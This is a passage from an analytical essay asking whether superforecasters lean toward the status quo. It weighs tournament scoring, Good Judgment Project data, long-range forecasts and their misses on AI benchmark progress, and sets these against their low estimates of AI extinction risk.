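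Good Judgment Inc. said it already knew about the flaw and had raised it with IARPA during the original tournament, where other participants voted against fixing it. It also said that the separate platform its superforecasters use has a proper scoring rule. The flaw doesn't easily explain a status-quo bias, since it would have favoured forecasters who overstated the chance of early change.

Prizes and titles, including the title of superforecaster, also distort forecasts, because a forecaster who wants to finish near the top may gain from taking risks. Sempere and Lawsen simulated tournaments of ten yes-or-no questions in which some skilled forecasters randomly answered 0% or 100% on the question they were least sure about. They reached the top five more often than equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly. Den Rooijen (2026) extended Aldous's model in a bachelor's thesis, *Competing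 in a Prediction Tournament*, and found that accurate forecasters could win more often by pushing small probabilities toward 0 and large ones toward 1, unless all their opponents did it too. Where most changes are unlikely, this tactic pushes forecasts toward no change, so it looks the same as a status-quo bias.

But a forecaster who is already well ahead has the opposite incentive. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that in a winner-takes-all contest, a forecaster who knows much more than everyone else can gain by moving toward the others' forecasts. If the true probability is 10% and everyone else says 50%, saying 30% makes winning more likely. Adding more questions doesn't remove this incentive. MacKay did much the same when he was leading a World Cup prediction contest in his mathematics department,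 switching to more cautious probabilities for the last few games. Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if each thinks they have a chance of winning and is unsure enough about what the other will say. It is unknown how much any of this affected the people who became superforecasters, but it gives no reason to expect a consistent push toward the status quo.

### What a high rank is evidence of

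A high rank held for several years is good evidence that a forecaster was more accurate than the competition on those questions. It doesn't show how close the forecasts came to the true probability, p, of each event, because every score includes the term p(1 − p) and nobody knows p. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) notes that the best contestants' errors can be roughly estimated from the spread of scores, but only with a model whose assumptions are hard to check. A tournament's ranking might look much the same whether all the entrants leaned toward the status quo or none did.

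Tournament scores are also much better evidence of accuracy at some probabilities than at others. If a forecaster halves every probability, detecting the habit by the two-standard-deviation test takes 64 questions about events with an even chance, and about 1,200 about events with a 5% chance. Tournament scores can therefore show that someone is good at telling a 25% chance from a 50% one, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a forecaster who says 0.38% should have said 3%.

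## Did superforecasters expect too little change in geopolitical tournaments?

On average, superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project expected about as much change as occurred, while most other forecasters expected too much. The record supports the claim that most tournament questions end in the status quo. It gives much less support to the claim that superforecasters expect too little change, although they did put the probability of change too low in the last days before questions closed. The tournament also had few questions about changes that looked very unlikely from the start, which are the ones most like AI extinction.

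### How often the status quo won

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) estimated that about 19% of the project's yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days ended in change. The study recoded the answers so that "yes" always meant a departure from the status quo, then estimated the share with a statistical model rather than a count. Tetlock and Mellers, who ran the project, are co-authors, but anyone can check the public data. For the 140 questions on which the study compared superforecasters with other people, the model's estimate is 20%, and the true figure probably lies between 14% and 28%.

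The status quo held about four times in five. Short deadlines are a major reason. One question, which opened in September 2011, was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of the year. It didn't, so the question counts as one where the status quo held, but Serbia became a candidate on 1 March 2012.

If a fifth of the questions ended in change, someone who answered 0% to every question would have had a Brier score of about 0.20, and someone who always answered 20% would have scored 0.16. Superforecasters averaged 0.08 thirty days before the questions resolved, which they can't have achieved by betting on the status quo every time.

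Simple rules like these are harder to beat than they look. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) asked 86 teams of researchers to forecast up to twelve measures, such as life satisfaction and political polarization, for each month of a year. The teams' average forecasts clearly beat all three of the study's statistical rules (past averages, random walks and straight-line trends) on only one measure. These researchers were not superforecasters, and the forecast period began in May 2020, when the pandemic made forecasting unusually hard. Still, the result suggests that expecting the future to resemble the past can be good judgement.

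### Noise, bias and information

Satopää and colleagues divided forecasters' errors into three parts, information, bias and noise, which they explain with a coin. The chance that two tosses will both come up heads is 25%. Information moves a forecaster who learns the result of the first toss to 50% or 0%. Bias leads a forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time to say 36%, which is too high on average. Noise moves a third forecaster to 50% or 0% because she hears about an unrelated toss. Her forecasts are right on average, but they vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

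The study estimated all three for several groups of forecasters, 30 days before each question resolved. It measured bias on a scale with no upper or lower limit, where zero is unbiased and a positive number means expecting too much change. These numbers are hard to interpret directly, but the model implies an average forecast for each group of

Φ((μ* + μ) / √(1 + δ)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ* is set so that Φ(μ*) is the true frequency of change, and μ and δ are the group's bias and noise. The table applies this formula to the study's estimates and includes the two simple rules for comparison.

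| Forecaster | Bias | Average chance given to change | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals without training | +0.36 | 37% | 0.19 |
| Ordinary teams with training | +0.22 | 31% | 0.14 |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 21% | 0.08 |
| Always "no change" | – | 0% | 0.20 |
| Always 20% | – | 20% | 0.16 |

Individuals without training forecast as if change were nearly twice as common as it was, and did hardly better than someone who ruled out any change. Superforecasters' average forecast was within a percentage point of the true rate of 20%. The 95% interval for their estimated bias runs from −0.30 to +0.12, which corresponds to average forecasts of about 16% to 26%, so they could have leaned modestly toward the status quo or away from it.

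Superforecasters do expect less change than other people, as critics say, but in this tournament other people expected too much change. By the study's estimates, about half of superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals came from less noise, nearly a third from less bias and the rest from better information. Their bias was smaller mostly because they did not exaggerate the chance of change.

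The main weakness of this evidence is that the model estimates only one bias per group, across likely and unlikely changes. Superforecasters could have assigned too little probability to unlikely changes and slightly too much to the rest, and still had an estimated bias near zero. This is hard to check because, according to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers picked questions on which a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%. Forecasts often fell below 10% as a deadline approached, but a change that is unlikely because little time remains differs from one that was improbable from the start.

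### What the training taught

The project's training took about an hour to read. It covered finding base rates in comparison classes (sets of similar past cases), statistical models, the cautious use of historical data and common biases. Volunteers who had taken a later version could tag their explanations with the principles they had used. Kokotajlo reports that using comparison classes was the only principle with a significant positive link to accuracy, and one superforecaster told him it was perhaps the most important part of the course.

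A base rate can point to a lower forecast or a higher one, as it did for pandemics in the XPT. If the course had made people too cautious about change, trained volunteers should have expected less of it than untrained ones, but the difference was small. Satopää and colleagues estimated a bias of +0.46 for individuals without training and +0.45 for those with it, and of +0.42 and +0.40 for teams. Training helped mainly by reducing noise. Working in a team reduced bias more than training did, from +0.42 to +0.31 among trained volunteers.

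Because the project assigned training at random, this is good evidence that an hour's instruction doesn't create a lean toward the status quo. It can't show whether years of feedback create one. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created", and the project didn't assign people to become superforecasters at random.

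### The last ten days

By the study's measure, superforecasters did expect too little change in roughly the last ten days before a question resolved. Their average forecast was below the true frequency of change, while the average for ordinary trained teams was not. This was the only period in which superforecasters were the more biased group. Slides from INSEAD (2023), the business school where Satopää works, call this a "bias blip".

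Satopää and colleagues suspect that superforecasters were trying too hard to come first and so reported lower probabilities than they believed, for example 0.5% instead of 5%. The same tactic helped forecasters win simulated tournaments. The researchers say they can't be sure of this explanation, but if it is right, the bias needn't affect forecasts made without a ranking to win.

They also looked at events that superforecasters gave an average chance below 5% with five days to go. About 1% of these happened, while none of the events that the trained teams put below 5% did. We would expect a frequency of 1% from well-calibrated forecasts averaging 1%, so this is little evidence against superforecasters. With only about 140 questions in the comparison, the 1% is also probably a single event.

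The blip may be partly an effect of how the study counts days. Tournament questions often close as soon as the change happens, so "ten days before resolution" means ten days before the event if it happens and ten days before the deadline if it doesn't. Suppose a coup has a 20% chance of happening within 180 days and is equally likely on every day. Ten days before a deadline that passes without a coup, a perfect forecaster says about 1%, because little time is left. Ten days before a coup, she says about 11% on average, because she doesn't know it is coming. Her forecasts average about 3%, yet nearly a fifth of the questions end in a coup. She appears badly biased toward the status quo though she made no mistake, while someone who exaggerates the chance of coups may appear unbiased.

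How much of the blip this explains depends on how many questions could close early. The same effect would have lowered the estimate at 30 days, which makes it less likely that superforecasters were leaning toward the status quo then.

### Why famous misses prove little

In June 2016, the month Britain voted to leave the European Union, superforecasters reportedly gave Leave a 23% chance. The result is weak evidence that they underestimated the chance of change, since someone who said 50% gave Leave about 2.2 times as much probability. It can't show that 23% was wrong, because events with a 23% chance happen nearly one time in four.

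Satopää and colleagues make a similar point about the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Hillary Clinton a 70% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election. Nobody can rerun the election to see how often she wins. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, so a test for bias needs many forecasts, and it must include all of them, even the ones nobody remembers. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 changes a 10% chance, about ten will happen, and those ten will look like mistakes to a critic searching for surprises.

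### Forecasts over 25 years

All of these results cover forecasts made months ahead at most. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. This is the closest available test of long-range judgement, because the forecasters gave explicit probabilities of change up to 25 years ahead and that time has now passed.

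The forecasters were not superforecasters. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, long before the Good Judgment Project existed. Some were specialists in the subject they were forecasting, and the others, whom the study calls generalists, were highly educated but not specialists in it. Nobody had selected them for accuracy or put them in elite teams, and they spent about a minute on each country. The study can therefore show whether thoughtful people expect too little change over 25 years, but not whether a record of short-range success makes this bias worse.

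Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving variables, meaning ones where between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years. They wanted to avoid questions that were hopeless, such as who will be US president in 25 years, or trivial, such as whether Iceland will build a nuclear bomb. Both groups of forecasters, in 1988 and 1997, judged whether each of 21 countries or other actors would declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers, and the border changes that occurred included Sudan's division and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory.

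| 25-year forecasts | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share that changed | 12% | 23% |
| Average forecast compared with that share | 6 points too high | 3 points too low |
| Brier score, always "no change" | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Brier score, always the true share | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Brier score, generalists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Brier score, specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

If people routinely expected too little change over long periods, the average forecast should have been too low on both subjects, but it was too high on nuclear weapons. It was too low on borders, which fits the critics' claim, but forecasters gave an average of about 20% to changes that happened 23% of the time. That gap is much smaller than the factor of eight between 0.38% and 3%. The study can't show how people handled much smaller probabilities, because forecasters answered in steps of ten percentage points and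 were told to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all the forecasts were zero.

Specialists clearly beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to raise false alarms, since experts on a danger have a professional interest in making it look serious. But when specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time (15 of 66 forecasts), compared with 45% for generalists (37 of 83). Specialists also caught more of the real changes, putting the chance above 50% in 51 of their 75 forecasts about changes that happened, compared with 46 of 160 for generalists. On borders, the two groups had similar rates of false alarms, 24% and 27%.

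This weakens one easy explanation of the XPT results, that experts always exaggerate the dangers they study. But it is only a small piece of evidence, because the specialists' success in spotting change depended on just three countries, and 1997 was a favorable time to predict change in them. One forecaster wrote then that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea followed in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists did better on nuclear weapons than on borders because the engineering behind a bomb is much better understood than the politics behind a secession. It isn't obvious whether AI risk is more like building a bomb or like a secession.

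The study also tested whether forecasters let risk build up over time. If an event has probability f in each period and the periods are independent, its probability over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

A 1% annual risk compounds to 63.4% over a century. Adding the annual risks gives 100%, which is too high, and averaging them gives 1%, which is far too low. A 10% chance over five years should compound to 19% over ten years and 41% over 25.

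Forecasters came closer to this formula than to simple addition. But when they gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years, their later forecasts were mostly lower than the formula implies. This could be the kind of error critics have in mind, where people anchor on the near future and don't allow enough for the extra time. It could also reflect a reasonable belief that the risk would fall, although Tetlock and colleagues doubt that this was true of 1997 to 2022. The superforecasters in the XPT didn't make this error about AI. Compounding their one-in-a-million estimate for extinction by 2030 gives about 0.001% by 2100, and their median estimate for 2100 was nearly 400 times that.

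The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war are the nearest thing in the study to a forecast of catastrophe. The average forecasts of the specialists and generalists on nuclear weapons were as follows:

| Chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in combat within | Specialists | Generalists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

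The specialists' 5% over ten years compounds to 40% over a century, which matches their forecast for the century. The generalists' 13% would compound to 75%, far above the 42% they gave. This is only a rough check, because it treats each group's averages as one person's forecasts. The specialists, who had the better record on proliferation, were more consistent and less worried about the next 25 years, but about as worried about the next hundred.

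No nuclear war happened, so the specialists got better scores. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, their average Brier score on the 10-year and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the generalists (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues conclude that an unexpected catastrophe will always displace the top forecasters if they were more dismissive of it than everyone else. They also raise a version of the selection argument, asking whether top forecasters might be "niche-adapted" to a world of ordinary outcomes and so more likely to be blindsided by rare, enormous ones. They can't test this with their data, because none of the outcomes they scored over the 25 years was such an event.

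## How have superforecasters' forecasts of AI progress turned out?

AI has progressed faster since 2022 than superforecasters expected, which is the strongest evidence in their record for a status-quo bias. In the XPT, they gave four AI results that have since happened an average probability of 9.7%, while domain experts gave them 24.6%. But superforecasters also expected far too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, which a general status-quo bias would not explain. By 2026, they expected about as much AI progress as experts did, and expected some of it sooner.

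A forecast can be wrong without being biased. The best way to judge whether the evidence at the time supported a higher forecast is to look at what other people concluded from it.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

The first big miss came in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, opened in August 2021. He asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems, by 30 June of each of the next four years. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two benchmarks test video recognition and recognition of images altered to fool the system. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool.

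When the forecasting contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%, according to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022). On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best system scored about 68%. Their forecasts had treated scores that high as very unlikely on both benchmarks. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than forecasters expected, but recognition of altered images improved more slowly than expected.

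The miss on MATH looks worse than it was because of timing. Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the day the forecasts resolved. A day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Timing does not explain the miss on MMLU in the same way.

These forecasters expected scores on MATH to pass 50% by 2025, so they had not assumed that nothing would change. Their forecast surprised Steinhardt, who would have predicted less progress. He thinks the typical machine learning researcher would have done worse than they did. When his group first released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any existing system.

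The contestants were also not superforecasters in the Good Judgment sense. Steinhardt recruited them through Hypermind, a separate platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. His follow-up, *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), calls them superforecasters, but it uses the word for any generalist with a strong track record. Eli Lifland, a contestant whom Steinhardt had called a superforecaster in his first post, replied that he was not one in the trademarked sense. The contest is therefore evidence about skilled forecasters in general, and provides little evidence about the traits Good Judgment's tournaments select for.

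Hypermind's website also limited how wide a forecast could be, which made some contestants look more certain than they were. Lifland guessed that without the limit, his range would have had a 40% chance of including the result for MMLU, but only about a 10% chance for MATH. The limit didn't affect a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026, for which Steinhardt paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500. The group's members expected AI to be much more transformative than the XPT superforecasters did, but they still underestimated its progress on MATH. They gave roughly a 25% chance to a score above 50.3%, a level that Minerva reached four years early.

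By July 2022 the public evidence was good enough for accurate forecasts. Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023 that month, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had another month and could read Steinhardt's predictions, but their forecasts for MMLU were again far too low. At one point their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing systems would already give 74.2%. This looks more like status-quo bias than failing to foresee Minerva does, because existing methods could probably already score higher than the forecast. But it is one forecast, and Steinhardt had just seen the previous year's forecasts fail on the same two benchmarks.

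### Four AI results that superforecasters thought unlikely

Real superforecasters answered similar questions in the XPT. In the first stage, around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Steinhardt attributes this to their not knowing about Minerva, which had just come out. He adds that some may have run out of time, and that domain experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva. Superforecasters raised their forecasts by the final stage, when at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. Their forecasts were still lower than the domain experts'.

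In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had known outcomes. These covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Three of the AI questions were about scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test on long passages. A fourth was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems achieved this in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

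| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Domain experts did better on all four questions, though the outcomes would have surprised them too. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so someone who misjudged that would have missed on every row. Together they are therefore probably little stronger evidence than a single question, for which the typical ratio is about 2.8 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that figure would apply only if the outcomes were independent.

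That is smaller than the eightfold gap on extinction. If superforecasters had also underestimated the risk of AI extinction by a factor of 2.8, correcting the error would raise their median from 0.38% to about 1.1%, still well below the experts' 3%. This is only a rough guide, because extinction depends on much more than AI's capabilities, and the experts may also have underestimated progress.

Some of the evidence for faster progress was also private. One person who entered both the Hypermind contest and the XPT commented on Steinhardt's second post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew the score of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, many months before the public. Failing to account for a result they couldn't see doesn't make superforecasters biased. But as far as anyone knows, most of the domain experts who gave the MMLU outcome a 25% chance lacked that information too.

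### Scores on all 38 questions

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about the third percentile.

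The individual forecasters nonetheless did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. FRI says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters had less than half the Brier score of a rule that always predicted no change. Their advantage over that rule seems to have disappeared on the XPT's questions, most of which had longer deadlines and more technical subjects.

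This hurts superforecasters' reputation, but it doesn't support the selection argument. If participants had generally leaned too far toward predicting no change, a rule that always predicted no change should have done even worse. It did at least as well, so participants seem to have lost about as much accuracy by expecting changes that never came, or by forecasting erratically, as by missing changes that did happen.

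Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. There is weak evidence that these medians beat a rule that predicts no change, but they did not beat a rule that extends past trends. Because AI benchmark scores change quickly, extending their trend means predicting large changes.

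FRI also tested whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risks. It divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If expecting too little change had lowered both short-run accuracy and estimates of extinction risk, the more accurate participants should have given higher estimates.

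But the test could easily miss a habit of always expecting little change, because it measured accuracy over all 38 questions. Someone with that habit would have lost points on AI benchmarks and regained some on green technology. A fairer test would compare accuracy on AI questions alone with estimates of AI risk, though even that would have few independent outcomes.

### Forecasts that were too high

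The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year was 0.32 million tonnes, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Both forecasts greatly overestimated progress, and the domain experts' medians were even further off.

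A later study found that superforecasters had expected too much of AI. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet plus several language models available in mid-2025. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless type of virus. After eight weeks, 5.2% of the people with language models had completed all three, compared with 6.6% of those without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

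Before the results came out, FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that superforecasters expected 8% of the internet-only group and 16% of the group with language models to succeed. The virologists expected 30% and 40%, and the biosecurity experts' forecasts fell in between. Ten of the 15 most accurate respondents were superforecasters, who made up fewer than half of the sample. With groups this small, the differences between them could be due to luck.

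| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green hydrogen in 2024, cost per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air in 2024, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Novices who completed the lab tasks with language models | 16% | 40% (virologists) | 5.2% |

In all three rows, superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did and came closer to the truth. They also expected less progress than the experts on the four AI results, but there they were further from the truth. So superforecasters may well expect less change than experts do across several technologies, which made them more accurate than the experts when a technology disappointed and less accurate when it advanced quickly. They still expected too much progress in all three rows, so scaling up their forecasts to correct for a status-quo bias would have made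 these three worse.

### Bias, distrust or missing knowledge?

A general status-quo bias fits the record poorly. It would have made superforecasters too pessimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture as well as AI, and it would have shown up more clearly in the Good Judgment Project, where their average forecast of change was about right 30 days before questions resolved. A supporter of the selection argument could reply that the bias applies only to unprecedented events, such as an AI winning gold at the Olympiad, whereas green hydrogen was an ordinary hope backed by government targets. The hydrogen result doesn't contradict this narrower claim, but far fewer resolved questions support it.

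Distrust of claims about AI would explain why superforecasters' forecasts were too low for AI but not for hydrogen. After seeing earlier promises about AI fail, they might reasonably have discounted new ones and gone too far. But superforecasters also expected language models to double novices' success in the laboratory, from 8% to 16%, and the models made no detectable difference. People who routinely dismissed claims about AI probably wouldn't have predicted such a large improvement. Superforecasters might have become less distrustful between 2022 and 2025, so the laboratory forecasts are better evidence about superforecasters now than about the people who gave 0.38% in the XPT.

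Lack of technical knowledge explains the first-stage forecasts for MATH better than either bias or distrust. Someone who thinks the record is 7%, when it is already 50%, will naturally consider 55% a remote possibility. Lack of knowledge may also explain why superforecasters expected so little growth in the things that drive AI progress. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares XPT forecasts with estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Superforecasters expected spending on training to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91.4%. Over ten years, the superforecasters' rates would multiply spending by about two to three, and Epoch's by about 19 to 660.

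Epoch's range is also an estimate, and nobody expects spending to grow by 91% a year indefinitely. Superforecasters may not have known the recent trend, or they may have known it and expected it to end soon. Only the second explanation would mean they leaned toward the status quo. The tournament's experts, who included specialists in other risks, expected growth of 5.7% to 19.5%, so they were also much closer to the superforecasters than to Epoch.

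A lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. Superforecasters spent months in the same tournament as domain experts and could read the experts' reasons, but still gave lower probabilities to fast progress. The domain experts themselves gave AI only an 8.6% chance of winning Olympiad gold. In the laboratory study, the virologists knew the most about the work and made the worst forecasts.

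Superforecasters' lack of AI knowledge probably explains much of the gap between them and domain experts on AI benchmarks, but it can't explain why both groups, along with Samotsvety and the Hypermind contestants, underestimated progress. Perhaps all of them found it hard to believe that such fast progress would continue, which could fairly be called a status-quo bias. But AI specialists who never competed in a Good Judgment tournament would share that bias, so it is weak evidence that the tournaments select for it.

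### Have superforecasters updated?

Superforecasters and experts were both still underestimating AI progress in early 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most thought it would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

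Participants in the same study also estimated how dangerous that ability would be. The median expert gave a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. Superforecasters' answers were similar. Their estimates rose about fivefold when they assumed that AI had the ability, which suggests that they had given a lower estimate of this risk partly because they expected AI to progress slowly. However, epidemics with 100,000 deaths have many precedents, and superforecasters might respond differently to a question about extinction.

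Forecasters have also revised their risk estimates downward. Parry and colleagues found that 26 of 65 respondents lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak after learning that language models hadn't helped novices in the laboratory. Nine raised it and the rest left it unchanged. The median for superforecasters and experts combined fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

By August 2025, a small pilot study had found that experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts of whether AI would speed up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), with FRI. Eight experts and ten superforecasters considered a scenario in which AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. In that scenario, the median expert gave a 20.5% chance that AI progress would accelerate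 threefold, and the median superforecaster gave 18%. The sample is too small for the difference of 2.5 percentage points to be meaningful.

Better evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started in June 2025 to survey experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says that the panel's superforecasters were given that title by Good Judgment. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that experts and superforecasters tend to forecast similar levels of progress on most of the panel's questions, even where their written reasons differ a great deal.

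The one question the panel has asked twice is what level AI will reach by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, compares the answers 264 experts and superforecasters gave in the summer of 2025 and nine months later. Superforecasters' average forecast rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The same people answered both times, so new recruits can't explain the change. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which halved the gap between the groups.

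On other questions in the 2026 survey, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts. The median superforecaster thought that by 2028 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, while the median expert said 2030 and the public said 2037. Superforecasters and experts both gave a median 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100. If it does, the median forecast for its arrival was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. If each date marks a 50% chance, the overall chance of AGI is about 40% (80% × 50%) by 2047 for superforecasters and by 2050 for experts.

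To count as AGI here, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks that matter, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. An earlier question from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also depended on panelists' judgements, and it caused confusion. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* gave a figure of 23% for rapid AI progress by 2030. FRI revised its account after readers pointed out that the question asked people to predict other panelists' judgements rather than give the event a probability.

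Raising a forecast after AI has improved is weaker evidence against status-quo bias than it looks, because someone who always expects the present to continue would do the same. Superforecasters' current predictions of further progress are better evidence. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took people about 1.5 hours. Superforecasters expected this to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year and 8 hours by 2028, about five times the April level.

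Even so, they may have been too cautious again. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That accounted for most of the increase that both superforecasters and experts had predicted for the whole year. To reach eight hours, the record would then have to grow by a factor of only about 2.6.

AI researchers also revised their views late. In a large survey of them, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between rounds held a year apart, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). People who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that respondents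 to a survey about the coming year were about right on most benchmarks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. They had volunteered for a survey on AI progress, so they probably knew more about the subject than most superforecasters.

Some outcomes will be hard to agree on. In 2026 FRI announced that several AI models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasting. Good Judgment Inc. objected in *Not So Fast* that FRI kept comparing newer models with forecasts that superforecasters had made once, in 2024. The company had already complained, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that FRI overstated superforecasters' confidence that AI would overtake them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but using old human forecasts does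 weaken the comparison.

The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a prominent writer on advanced AI, will affirm that AGI exists. In 2022 superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

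## Do the low extinction estimates rest on habit or on reasons?

Superforecasters gave specific reasons for their low estimates of extinction from AI, and some of their estimates fit those reasons in ways that a blanket expectation of no change can't explain. But in 2023 FRI had a group of sceptics, most of them superforecasters, debate the risk for eight weeks with people who were more worried about it. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and their estimates barely changed. That assumption may be the tournament habit that critics describe, but it may also be a fair lesson from history. The more worried participants, who had not been selected for tournament scores, also changed their estimates little.

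Forecasters whose low extinction estimates rest on reasons should raise them when asked to assume that one of those reasons is false. If the estimates come from habit and the arguments only justify them, they should stay low whatever premises the forecasters are asked to accept.

### What the forecasters wrote

During the XPT, each team summarised its members' arguments about AI catastrophe and AI extinction. The arguments from base rates come closest to habit. Several teams pointed out that AI had disappointed people before. One wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had a record of extreme optimism, and another mentioned bold claims by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that had not come true.

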